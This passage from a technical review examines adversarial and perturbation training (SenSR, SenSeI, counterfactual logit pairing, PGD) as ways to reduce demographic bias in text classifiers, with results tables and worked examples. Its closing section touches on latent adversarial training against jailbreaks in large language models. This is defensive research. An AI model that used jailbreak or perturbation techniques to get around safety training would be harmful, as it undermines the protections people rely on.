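2. For each example, search for the embedding $e_i^*$ that maximises $L(\theta, e, y_i) - \lambda \, d(e_i, e)^2$.
3. Update the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0, \; \lambda + \alpha(\overline{d^2} - \epsilon)\}$, where $\overline{d^2}$ is the average of $d(e_i, e_i^*)^2$ over the batch.
4. Update the model on the perturbed embeddings with their original labels: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \, \overline{\nabla_\theta L(\theta, e_i^*, y_i)}$.

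The search in step 2 climbs the gradient of the loss as PGD does, but uses a penalty instead of a projection. Movement inside the sensitive subspace has no penalty because the fair distance ignores it. Movement in the other directions has a penalty of $\lambda$ times its squared length. If the loss is roughly linear and its gradient in those directions is $g_o$, the movement that maximizes the loss minus the penalty is $g_o/(2\lambda)$. For example, if $g_o$ has length 4 and $\lambda$ is 20, the movement has length 0.1.

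Step 3 sets the multiplier $\lambda$. In SenSR, $\epsilon$ limits the average squared fair distance in a batch, whereas in PGD it limits the length of each perturbation. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the average squared fair distance is 0.3, $\lambda$ rises, which makes the next perturbations shorter. If the average is 0.05, $\lambda$ falls. Because the limit applies to the average, some texts can move much further than others.

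In their code, Yurochkin and colleagues split the search into two stages. The first moves the perturbation only within the subspace, and the second takes smaller steps in all directions. The first stage has no explicit limit, so the number and size of its steps determine how far the perturbation moves. The researchers found that too small a step in this stage can leave the bias in place, while a large one does no apparent harm. In the second stage, too large a step can stop the model from learning its task.

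Yurochkin and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, SenSR yields a model on which this attack has little effect, as long as some model of the chosen type is both accurate and fair. Errors in the fair metric weaken this guarantee by adding a term to the bound that more training data does not shrink.

### What the attack does to a linear model

A linear classifier shows why the restriction matters. Suppose it computes a score $w \cdot e$, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The margin $m = y(w \cdot e)$ is positive when the answer is right, and the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Let the perturbation move the embedding by at most $\epsilon$, and only along one sensitive direction, a vector $u$ of length 1. The most it can do is reduce the margin by $\epsilon|w \cdot u|$, so the worst-case loss is

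$$\log\left(1 + e^{-m + \epsilon|w \cdot u|}\right) \approx \log(1 + e^{-m}) + \epsilon(1-p)\,|w \cdot u|$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The extra term penalises $w \cdot u$, the weight on the demographic direction, and no other weight. Without the restriction, the penalty would contain $\|w\|$, the length of the whole weight vector. The following table applies both attacks, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, to the earlier example of a classifier that relies on qualifications and gender:

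| Weights (qualifications, gender) | Margin lost to an undirected attack | Margin lost to a gender-only attack |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 2.06 | 0.50 |
| (4, 0) | 2.00 | 0 |
| (3.87, 1) | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Under the gender-only attack, putting less weight on qualifications no longer helps. Only relying less on gender does.

This design also avoids a problem with attacking an attribute classifier, where slightly perturbing a clear gender signal can make the model rely on it more. For example, a logistic classifier whose only feature is a noise-free gender signal of ±1, correlated with the label at 0.6, has a gender weight of 1.39 without an attack. When the attack raises the task loss along the gender direction, the weight falls to 0.99 at $\epsilon = 0.25$, to 0.31 at 0.5, and to exactly zero from 0.6 upwards. A larger $\epsilon$ does not reverse the bias, because the attack changes direction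 whenever the weight changes sign.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) proves a more general result for linear models and many common losses. If the sensitive attribute can move without limit, the worst-case loss is finite only when the model gives that attribute zero weight. If the attribute has a limited range, training minimises the worst loss over all versions of each person with the attribute changed. In both cases, allowing small movements in other directions adds an ordinary penalty on the other weights.

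For a linear model, a strong enough attack has the same effect on the demographic weight as projection, which deletes the sensitive directions from the embeddings before training. This leaves open whether the attack adds anything beyond what projection does in a neural network.

### The name experiment

Yurochkin and colleagues trained a small neural network to label single words such as "smart" and "anxiety" as positive or negative. They then applied it to 94 first names, 49 typical of white Americans and 45 typical of African Americans. The race gap is the difference between the two groups' average log-odds of a positive label, and the gender gap compares male and female names in the same way. The cuisine gap compares "Let's go get Italian food" with "Let's go get Mexican food", to check whether the effect reaches beyond names. All figures are averages over ten runs:

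| | Accuracy (%) | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95 | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Gender direction removed from embeddings | 94 | 6.85 | 4.33 | 3.44 |
| Undirected robust training | 94 | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Projection | 94 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR | 94 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, subspace from the test names | 93 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

A race gap of 7.01 means that the typical odds of a positive label were about 1,100 times as high for the white names. With SenSR, the factor was about 1.35. Undirected robust training, which penalizes movement equally in every direction, reached the same accuracy but left a race gap 13 times as large as SenSR's. This is the most direct evidence that targeting demographic directions helps, although the task is very simple.

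SenSR also did better than projection. Reduced sensitivity to the 50 directions cannot explain this, because projection already removes them from the input. The advantage probably comes from the small movements that SenSR allows outside the subspace, which reduce the model's sensitivity to demographic traces that the 50 directions miss. Undirected training, which relies on such movements alone, beat projection on the gender and cuisine gaps. Projection followed by undirected robust training would test this, but Yurochkin and colleagues do not report that combination.

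The last row of the table shows overfitting when Yurochkin and colleagues defined the subspace with the same 94 names they used to measure the gaps. The race gap fell to 0.11, but the cuisine gap was 1.11, almost five times that of ordinary SenSR. The model had learned to treat those names alike, and less of the effect carried over to other words. Judged only by the race and gender gaps, this version would have looked the fairest. The cuisine gap comes from a single pair of sentences, so it is only a rough warning about how well the method generalises. Even the main version had some overlap, since 32 of the 94 test names also appear in the baby-name list.

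SenSR reduced accuracy more in a second experiment, which used census records instead of text to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. It cut the root mean square TPR gap between men and women from 0.179 to 0.068, but balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rates of all classes, fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. Projection kept balanced accuracy at 82.7%, and changing the recorded race and gender never altered its predictions. However, it left a gender gap of 0.145 because other features still indicated gender.

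### Penalising changes in the output

SenSR trains the model to give the right label on perturbed examples, so a single loss has to serve both accuracy and fairness. SenSeI, the later method of Yurochkin and Sun, separates them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, e, y)\right] + \rho \, \max_{e'} \, \mathbb{E}\left[D(h(e), h(e'))\right]$$

where the average fair distance between $e$ and $e'$ must stay within $\epsilon$. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean examples. The second is the largest change in output that the perturbation can cause, whatever the correct label. $D$ is the mean squared difference between the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The factor $\rho$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The fairness term alone would be satisfied by a model that gives the same output for every text, so the first term is essential.

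With the new objective, the gradient search has to start from a small random perturbation of the embedding. At the unperturbed embedding, $e' = e$, so the squared difference and its gradient are both zero and the search would never move.

A simpler alternative needs no gradient search at all. Counterfactual logit pairing (CLP), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2018, swaps an identity term in the text at random and penalises the resulting change in the logit:

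$$L(x, y) + \gamma \, |g(x) - g(x')|$$

Here $x'$ is the altered text, $g$ is the logit and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yurochkin and Sun compared SenSeI with SenSR and with a version of CLP that squares the difference. For each dataset, they computed embeddings with a fine-tuned BERT and then trained only a small network on top of them, so none of the methods changed the encoder. These are their results for toxic comments, averaged over ten runs:

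| Toxic comments | Balanced accuracy | Counterfactual consistency | CTF score | Spread of accuracy across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.807 | 0.621 | 0.072 | 0.081 |
| SenSeI | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.029 | 0.052 |
| SenSR | 0.794 | 0.729 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| CLP | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 | 0.056 |

Training used a random 25 of the 50 identity terms. All three methods raised consistency by 11 to 15 points and lowered balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points. SenSeI had the highest consistency, but its one-point lead over CLP is much smaller than the reported uncertainty of four to five points. Yurochkin and Sun argue that a gradient search should generalise better to unseen terms because it can perturb any comment, while CLP can alter only comments that contain a listed term. The results are compatible with a small advantage for gradient search but do not establish one. SenSR,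 which also uses a gradient search, did worse than CLP on every fairness measure in the table.

On biographies the three methods were almost indistinguishable:

| Biographies | Balanced accuracy | Counterfactual consistency | CTF score | Root mean square TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.842 | 0.942 | 0.028 | 0.120 |
| SenSeI | 0.843 | 0.977 | 0.003 | 0.086 |
| SenSR | 0.842 | 0.976 | 0.004 | 0.087 |
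| CLP | 0.841 | 0.974 | 0.005 | 0.087 |

Each method cut the TPR gap by more than a quarter without reducing accuracy. SenSeI and SenSR took 60 gradient steps to find each perturbation, but CLP got nearly the same result by comparing each biography with its pronoun-swapped version. The worst-case search therefore added very little here. One likely reason is that the subspace came from pronoun-swapped pairs, so the search covered much the same variation that CLP samples directly.

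The fair metric can also be useful without retraining. Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, adjusted the outputs of a trained model so that texts a short fair distance apart received similar scores. On toxic comments, this reached a consistency of 0.844 and a balanced accuracy of 0.803, both better than SenSeI's. On biographies, consistency was higher than SenSeI's (0.988 against 0.977), but balanced accuracy was slightly lower (0.834 against 0.843). Unlike training-time methods, this method needs a collection of other texts to compare each new text with. Still, its results suggest that much of the benefit comes from a good fair metric, and less from the gradient search.

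### Who chooses the directions

This method requires someone to decide which differences should not matter, because that cannot be derived mathematically. Dwork and colleagues proposed leaving the decision to regulators or civil rights organisations. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree, so a metric can at least encode the cases on which they agree.

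They also learn the metric from judgements about pairs. A person says whether two examples are comparable, and the method fits a metric under which the probability of "yes" is $2/(1 + e^{d^2})$, where $d$ is the fair distance between the examples. This probability is 1 when $d = 0$ and 0.24 when $d^2 = 2$. The method tolerates inconsistent answers better than SVD does. But the experiments used rules in place of human raters, so they did not test how well it works with real disagreements. For the word embeddings, the rules counted any two names as comparable, but not a positive word and a negative one.

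Garg and colleagues examined toxic comments that models trained ordinarily and with strong CLP classified differently. In 83 cases only the ordinary model classified the comment as toxic, and in 20 cases only the CLP model did. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 comments, and none of the 20, had an asymmetric counterfactual, a swap that should change the answer. The penalty had removed information that the classifier needed to protect the targeted group.

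Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments did not solve the problem. The average change in toxicity probability after a swap still fell from 0.241 to 0.029 on toxic comments. Garg and colleagues trace this to the training, which made the word embeddings of different identity terms nearly identical. Strong CLP also had little effect on terms outside the training list. On non-toxic comments, it reduced the average change from 0.140 to 0.002 for listed terms, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for others.

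Another difficulty is deciding what else should change along with the attribute. Ehyaei and colleagues give an example in which gender affects education and both affect income. Changing only the recorded gender leaves education and income as they were. If they change as a result of the new gender, the two versions of the person are 4 units apart on the remaining features, which is a large distance under a metric that ignores only gender. Pronoun swaps have the same limitation as changing only the recorded gender, because a biography may still mention a women's college after "she" has become "he".

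### Whether demographic information is linear

A sensitive subspace can work well only if the embedding space encodes demographic information mostly linearly. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, tested this on eight datasets and a wide range of models, including BERT, Llama and OpenAI's embedding models. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to recognise identity groups from the same embeddings. If the information were strongly nonlinear, the neural network should have performed better. Overall, the linear classifier performed slightly better, but the difference was negligible.

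The exceptions matter for debiasing because they include two of the datasets researchers use most. On Bias in Bios, both classifiers recognised gender almost perfectly. On Jigsaw's comments and the dialectal tweets, the neural network did significantly better. Its advantage on Jigsaw persisted when Schröder and colleagues tested the classifiers on other datasets, so it did not come only from overfitting to Jigsaw's labels. Jigsaw was also their largest dataset, and smaller ones may contain too few examples to reveal nonlinear structure. The evidence for a linear subspace is therefore strong for gender in biographies and weaker for the many identity groups in toxic comments.

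Even if a linear classifier can predict an attribute from the embedding, a few directions may not capture all the information about it. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that gender information is spread across hundreds of directions, far more than the 25 or 50 used here. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) likewise describes sensitive information as spanning several correlated directions in models that combine images and text. Adding directions captures more of the attribute but also excludes more of the embedding from the fair distance, including some legitimate evidence.

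The directions also have to be found again for each model. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that large language models spread information about race and ethnicity across many internal features, and that models differ in whether they emphasise geography, language, culture or history. Matched sentences can provide the necessary pairs. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which studies models up to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, uses 340 pairs for each of gender, race, religion and age. The sentences in each pair are identical except for a contrast such as "Christian neighbor" and "Muslim neighbor". SVD could turn the differences between the paired sentences into a sensitive subspace, as with the pronoun-swapped biographies.

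## When training for robustness narrows group gaps and when it widens them

Some experiments find that training a model for robustness makes it fairer, and others find the opposite. They disagree partly because they use "fairness" to mean different things and perturb different parts of the input. Robustness training tends to narrow the gap between two groups if its perturbations cover the features the model uses to distinguish them. It can widen the gap if one group's examples lie close to the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes.

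Apart from AdvSumm and the name experiment with SenSR, the evidence that robustness training narrows group gaps in text comes from methods that replace words instead of using FGM or PGD. The evidence that it widens them comes from training with PGD and similar attacks, but on images and tables of personal records.

### Three kinds of gap

Studies of image recognition usually report gaps between classes, such as when a model recognises 94% of cars but 65% of cats. The TPR gap is the difference in accuracy between demographic groups within one class. A robustness gap between demographic groups is a difference in how easily a small perturbation turns right answers into wrong ones. For example, a model might recognise 90% of both male and female surgeons on ordinary text, but only 70% of the men and 40% of the women under attack.

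Nanda and colleagues (2021) measured unequal robustness, which they called "robustness bias", on photographs, including two collections of faces. According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, their code uses the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest change that makes a model wrong. Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2023) point out in *FARMUR* that the networks in that study were trained in the ordinary way. The study is therefore evidence that robustness can be unequal, but not that adversarial training causes the inequality.

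### Replacing words in toxic comments and biographies

Pruksachatkun and colleagues used certified robustness training, which aims to guarantee that no permitted combination of word replacements changes the prediction. They trained a small convolutional network (CNN) with interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes the range of values each layer could produce under any permitted replacement. These ranges give an upper limit on the loss, and training lowers that limit. PGD instead gives a lower limit on the worst loss, because a more damaging perturbation than the one it found may exist. They trained BERT with SAFER, which uses texts with randomly replaced words. Unlike FGM and PGD, IBP and SAFER don't use a gradient to choose the perturbation.

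The permitted replacements were words with similar meanings. "Girl" could become "girls" or "women", but not "boy". A second version of each method added gender pairs such as "he" and "she". These are the results on Jigsaw's comments, where AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one:

| | AUC | Equalized-odds score | False positive part | True positive part |
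|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, ordinary training | 0.957 | 0.508 | 0.197 | 0.311 |
| CNN, IBP | 0.913 | 0.184 | 0.005 | 0.179 |
| CNN, IBP with gender pairs | 0.947 | 0.237 | 0.062 | 0.175 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 0.914 | 0.553 | 0.290 | 0.263 |
| BERT, SAFER | 0.918 | 0.286 | 0.144 | 0.142 |
| BERT, SAFER with gender pairs | 0.968 | 0.347 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

Without gender pairs, the equalized-odds score fell by 64% for the CNN and by 48% for BERT, but some of this may not be a real gain. Pruksachatkun and colleagues warn that the score doesn't measure how well the model performs, since a model that recognises no toxic comments has equal true positive rates for every group. The false positive part of the CNN's score was 0.005, which could mean that the CNN treats all groups alike or that it flags very few comments. Their tables give only the differences between the rates, so we can't tell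 which. BERT might also have flagged fewer comments. Its AUC did not fall, but AUC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a comment.

The score was worse with gender pairs added than with plain robustness training alone, though still much better than with ordinary training. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest that the pairs help only with comments about men and women, whereas the score also covers transgender and non-binary people and several sexual orientations. This explains why the pairs might not help, but not why they would make the score worse. For the CNN, the whole increase in the score came from false positives. Both models also had a higher AUC with the pairs, and if they also flagged more comments, the groups' false positive rates could differ more.

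On biographies the pattern was reversed. The gap here is the true positive part of the equalized-odds score:

| | Accuracy | TPR differences |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, ordinary training | 0.787 | 0.131 |
| CNN, IBP | 0.743 | 0.127 |
| CNN, IBP with gender pairs | 0.749 | 0.104 |
| CNN, gender direction removed from embeddings | 0.767 | 0.106 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 0.796 | 0.148 |
| BERT, SAFER | 0.744 | 0.134 |
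| BERT, SAFER with gender pairs | 0.761 | 0.097 |

Synonyms alone lowered the CNN's accuracy by more than four points and hardly changed the gap. The gender pairs narrowed it, presumably because they cover both groups that the measure compares. But removing the gender direction from the word embeddings before training produced nearly the same gap with about half the loss of accuracy.

Combining that removal with IBP gave the CNN its lowest gap on biographies, 0.101. On toxic comments, the same combination scored 0.459, far worse than IBP alone. The improvements from robustness and debiasing methods are therefore not simply additive.

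Pruksachatkun and colleagues also looked at which words most influenced the predictions, using comments that the ordinary model had wrongly flagged as toxic and the robust model had not. Among the five most influential words in each comment, gender words appeared 37 times with the ordinary CNN and 23 times with IBP. For BERT, the count fell from 69 to 37 with SAFER. This selection favours examples where robustness training helped, so the counts are weak evidence of how much either model relies on gender words in general.

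### Robust training on invented hiring data

Minch, Vu and Warren found a clearer improvement in a simpler setting in *Fast & Fair*, a student project at Emory University. They created synthetic hiring data with two features, then shifted the features in one direction for group A and the opposite direction for group B, so that some qualified members of group A looked unqualified and some unqualified members of group B looked qualified.

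One study trained a classifier against the worst perturbation within a radius of 0.18, using a second-order approximation of the loss in place of PGD's gradient steps. The difference between the groups' hiring rates fell from 15.2 to 2.5 percentage points. The gap in true positive rates fell less, from 17.9 to 12.7 points, and test accuracy dropped from 78% to 73%. Where robust training helped, it generally helped more than random perturbations, so the benefit did not come from noise alone.

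Minch and colleagues expected robust training to help when two similar people from different groups receive different answers. Their data fit this description almost by design. The experiment therefore shows that the effect can occur, but it is weak evidence about how often it occurs in real data.

### A group close to the decision boundary

Adversarial training can instead widen the gap between groups when protecting one group from perturbations causes more errors elsewhere. Suppose a classifier places each biography on a line and labels everyone to the right of its decision boundary a surgeon. There are 100 surgeons from group A at position 2, 20 surgeons from group B at 0.5, and 100 people in other jobs at −0.5.

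With the boundary at 0, everybody gets the right answer. Group A's surgeons are 2 units from it and group B's are only 0.5. An attack with $\epsilon = 1$ can move group A's surgeons no further than 1, which is still on the correct side. It can move group B's surgeons to −0.5 and the people in other jobs to 0.5, both on the wrong side. The table counts errors among the 220 people for three possible boundaries:

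| Boundary | No attack | Attack with ε = 0.4 | Attack with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At $\epsilon = 0.4$, a boundary at 0 still classifies everyone correctly under attack. At $\epsilon = 1$, training that minimises errors under attack places the boundary at 0.75, because sacrificing group B produces 20 errors and protecting it produces 100. The model now misclassifies group B's surgeons even without an attack. The true positive rate is 100% for group A and zero for group B.

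The change happens once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.5, half the distance between group B's surgeons and the people in other jobs. Group size also matters. If group B had 150 surgeons, a boundary at −0.75 would produce the fewest errors, and those errors would fall on the people in other jobs.

In real data, classes usually overlap. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for two equally common classes whose examples follow bell curves centred at $+\eta$ and $-\eta$, one wider than the other. The wide class is harder to classify. An attack can move each example by $\epsilon$ towards the other class, so the best robust boundary is the best ordinary boundary for curves centred at $\pm(\eta - \epsilon)$. Moving the centres closer together shifts this boundary towards the wide class.

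For instance, if the wide class has centre 2 and standard deviation 2, and the narrow class has centre −2 and standard deviation 1, then setting $\epsilon = 1$ moves the best boundary from −0.34 to 0.24. The error rate on unperturbed examples rises from 12.1% to 18.9% in the wide class and falls from 4.8% to 1.3% in the narrow one.

This gap between classes can create a gap between demographic groups. If 60% of women and 20% of men belong to the wide class, the difference between their overall error rates grows from 2.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The TPR gap stays at zero if the model recognises men and women equally well within each class. Robustness training would then appear to harm women when measured by overall accuracy, but to have no effect on equal opportunity.

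### Experiments on images

Xu and colleagues found that PGD training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs divided equally among ten classes, reduced accuracy more for cats than for cars and improved robustness less. The error rate on unperturbed photographs rose from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats and from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. Under attack, the error rate was 100% for both classes after ordinary training, but 82.7% for cats and 34.3% for cars after PGD training.

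However, errors on unperturbed photographs roughly tripled in both classes. Accuracy also fell for cars, the easier class, although the theorem predicts that it should improve. Part of the wider gap may therefore come from a general loss of accuracy rather than from particular harm to the harder class.

*TRIX* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2025) describes the same pattern, in which classes with distinctive features become more robust while classes with overlapping features stay vulnerable. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2022) reports that larger perturbations widen the gap in robust accuracy between classes. None of these three studies measures bias against a demographic group.

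Mousavi and colleagues trained a network to predict age from photographs of faces and compared its robustness across racial groups. They defined a group's robustness as the average distance from its photographs to the decision boundary, counting wrongly classified photographs as zero. They measured unfairness as the variance of these averages across groups. Adversarial training with TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's output when the input is perturbed, made the variance 10.43 times as large.

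The roughly tenfold rise in variance does not necessarily mean that the least robust group fell behind, because variance grows with the square of distance. If training had moved every group 3.2 times further from the decision boundary, the variance would have grown about tenfold even though every group became more robust and the ratios between groups stayed the same. Comparing the ratio of the least robust group's distance to the average before and after training would show whether that group fell behind.

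Their remedy continues adversarial training only for the less robust groups and gives the others ordinary training. It lowered the variance by 19% and overall robustness by 2%. The variance was still more than eight times as large as after ordinary training.

### Experiments on personal records

The evidence closest to FGM and PGD training on text comes from tabular data, where demographic groups and accuracy have been studied along with robustness. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, used 45,222 census records from the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They removed sex from the input and trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, with and without PGD.

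The gaps below are men's rates minus women's, in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The parity gap compares the shares that the model labels as high earners. The attack at test time has $\epsilon = 0.3$ in standardised units:

| | Balanced accuracy, clean → attacked (%) | Parity gap, clean → attacked | TPR gap, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.5 → 64.1 | 19.0 → 23.9 | 12.2 |
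| Logistic regression, PGD | 74.0 → 71.9 | 18.5 → 19.2 | 17.3 |
| Neural network, ordinary | 78.3 → 62.8 | 18.6 → 24.2 | 8.0 |
| Neural network, PGD | 77.5 → 74.2 | 18.3 → 18.9 | 8.7 |

PGD training hardly changed the parity gap on clean data, but it reduced the gap's growth under attack by 86% for logistic regression and 90% for the neural network. Logistic regression's TPR gap on clean data rose by five points, though this rise is uncertain because the gap varied by four to five points between runs. For the same models, PGD training could therefore appear to help fairness, harm it or leave it unchanged, depending on the measure.

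Rivas and Frank cite Sooksatra and Rivas (2021), who found that adversarial training can increase unfairness, as measured by equalized odds, on the same census data.

In *Towards Fair and Robust Classification*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2022) reduced the parity gap by adjusting the training data, then added PGD training to see whether the model stayed fair. The gap grew again on the census data and on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. In some COMPAS settings, it kept growing as they gave the adversarial loss more weight. When they did PGD training first, the adjustments removed little of the gap.

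Sun and colleagues attribute this to bias in the adversarial examples, whose labels had a correlation of up to 0.85 with the protected attribute. But each adversarial example keeps the label and group of its original, so a full set has the same correlation as the original data. The 0.85 was presumably measured on a subset of the examples or on the model's predicted labels.

The result for reweighing, one of their two adjustments, may have a simpler explanation. Reweighing gives each record a weight so that label and group become independent. If the perturbed copies do not carry these weights, training on them brings back the original correlation between label and group. Applying the weights to the adversarial loss too should prevent this when PGD is combined with reweighted data.

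### What the perturbation can reach

Four of these results make more sense when set beside the features that each method could perturb:

| | Could the perturbation change the features that separate the groups? | Gap before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pruksachatkun and colleagues, biographies, synonyms | No, "he" could not become "she" | 0.131 → 0.127 |
| Pruksachatkun and colleagues, biographies, gender pairs | Yes, for listed words | 0.131 → 0.104 |
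| Minch and colleagues, invented data | Yes, both features | 0.152 → 0.025 |
| Rivas and Frank, logistic regression | Only partly | 0.190 → 0.185 |

In the experiment in the last row, Rivas and Frank perturbed six numeric columns, such as age and weekly working hours, and left categories such as occupation and marital status fixed. On the same census data, Sun and colleagues found an association of 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, between gender and the "relationship" column. A model can infer sex from that column, and perturbing working hours does nothing to discourage the model from doing so.

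The exception is toxic comments, where the equalized-odds score fell sharply even though the synonym lists contained no explicit swaps of gender or sexual orientation. Robustness training may have made the models less sensitive to single words in general, or the models may simply have flagged fewer comments.

Perturbing embeddings in every direction also covers changes in demographic features if $\epsilon$ is large enough. But a large $\epsilon$ can also make training reduce accuracy for a group whose texts lie near the decision boundary. For example, if swapping a pronoun moves an embedding by 1 unit and a small group's texts lie 0.5 units from the boundary, an undirected perturbation of size 1 covers the swap but can also push those texts across the boundary. SenSR reduces this conflict by allowing large perturbations only along demographic directions.

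### Constraining the gap during training

Another solution is to train for robustness and fairness together. Sun and colleagues did this by adding a penalty on the parity gap to the adversarial loss. On the census data, this could reduce the gap to 0.009, while accuracy fell by at most 4.24% in any setting. After the early stages of training, the gradients of the fairness and robustness terms were nearly perpendicular in most settings, so a small step that improved one had little effect on the other. This is consistent with the finding that PGD training alone leaves the clean parity gap almost unchanged.

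Rivas and Frank instead require the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities to stay below a budget $\tau$ during training. At $\tau = 0.015$, the averages may differ by at most $\sqrt{0.015} \approx 0.12$. For logistic regression, this limit cut the clean parity gap from 18.5 to 9.1 points, but balanced accuracy fell from 74.0% to 69.1% and the TPR gap went from 17.3 points in men's favour to 3.0 in women's.

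They explain the reversal by splitting the parity gap into three parts. With $\pi$ as the share of true high earners in a group, and subscripts for men and women:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Parity gap} = {} & \pi_m(\text{TPR}_m - \text{TPR}_w) + (1-\pi_m)(\text{FPR}_m - \text{FPR}_w) \\ & + (\pi_m - \pi_w)(\text{TPR}_w - \text{FPR}_w)\end{aligned}$$

The last part remains even if the model satisfies equalized odds. For example, if 30% of men and 10% of women are high earners, and the model has a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.05 for both, the parity gap is $0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.11$. Closing it requires a higher true or false positive rate for women than for men. Under attack, women's true positive rate with the tightest budget was about 20 points higher than men's for logistic regression and 22.5 points higher for the neural network.

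Most of the reduction at $\tau = 0.015$ came from worse outcomes for men. With logistic regression, the share of men labelled as high earners fell by 8.4 points, while the share of women rose by only about one point. Among true high earners, the share correctly labelled fell by 15.8 points for men and rose by 4.5 points for women. Rivas and Frank did not apply the same fairness constraint to ordinary training, so their experiment can't show whether PGD made the constraint easier or harder to meet.

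Fairness and robustness may conflict. In *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2024) find that enforcing fairness can make a model less robust, and that a key factor is how far each group is from the decision boundary. In the surgeon example, moving the boundary back from 0.75 to 0 restores group B's true positive rate, but an attack of size 1 then causes 120 errors instead of 20.

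## Gradient perturbations in large generative models

Most of the experiments so far used classifiers with well under a billion parameters. Chatbots run on much larger models that generate text one token at a time. Nearly all of these models are "decoder-only", meaning a single stack of layers processes the prompt and predicts each next token. FGM and PGD are still possible in these models because the loss has a gradient for every embedding, but using them to reduce bias is harder.

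### Obstacles in decoder-only models

A classifier's loss compares one prediction with one correct label. A generative model's loss adds up over the tokens of a reference text $y$:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Someone has to supply that text. AdvSumm could use the reference summaries in its training data, but a request for career advice has many good answers. The bias may also lie in how the advice to a woman differs from the advice to a man, even if neither answer is wrong on its own. In that case, a perturbation that raises the loss on one reference answer may have little to do with gender.

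Another option is to choose a bad answer and push the model towards it. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, pair statements such as "I insult people" with a reply that disagrees. PGD pushes the model towards agreeing, and training teaches it to disagree anyway. This works only if the wrong answer is known in advance. When a model is asked which sex often has trouble repaying loans, neither "women" nor "men" is the right answer, and a fair model would give both the same probability.

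The place to add the perturbation is also less obvious. AdvSumm perturbed the encoder's output, which a decoder-only model doesn't have. It has a vector for each token after every layer, called a hidden state. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) writes the computation with a perturbation after layer $l$ as

$$f_{l+1 \to L}\big(f_{1 \to l}(g(x)) + \delta\big)$$

where $g$ looks up the embeddings, $f_{1 \to l}$ is the first $l$ layers and $f_{l+1 \to L}$ is the rest. Training on such perturbations is known as latent adversarial training. Merzouk and colleagues perturb the embeddings and four layers at once. The choice of tokens matters too. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, found that a defence applied only to the last token fails, because later layers carry perturbations over from earlier tokens.

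The extra passes require a lot of computation in a large model. He et al. estimate that eight PGD steps take about two thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. They reduced the total by 29.6% on average, partly by computing the attacks on a slimmed-down copy of the model, but lost some robustness. The extra computation matters less when the training set is tiny. Merzouk et al. used 16 PGD steps per batch and still finished within minutes on one graphics card, because they trained on only 66 statements.

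Commercial interfaces return text and sometimes probabilities, but no gradients, so only the developer can apply FGM or PGD to a closed model. Outsiders can change the input and observe the output. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports that such changes flipped 5.41% of Claude 4 Sonnet's judgements, compared with a baseline of 1.33% from the model's ordinary inconsistency. Outsiders can also change the instructions. *Auto-Search and Refinement* (2025) describes an automated search, usable on both closed and open models, for added wording that reduces gender bias.

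### Perturbation training for safety

Despite these obstacles, researchers have trained open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on perturbed hidden states, but for safety. Merzouk and colleagues tested resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), general ability and needless refusals. None of the benchmarks they list measures demographic bias. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses PGD to stop models from leaking private data. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) concern robustness to attacks such as jailbreaks.

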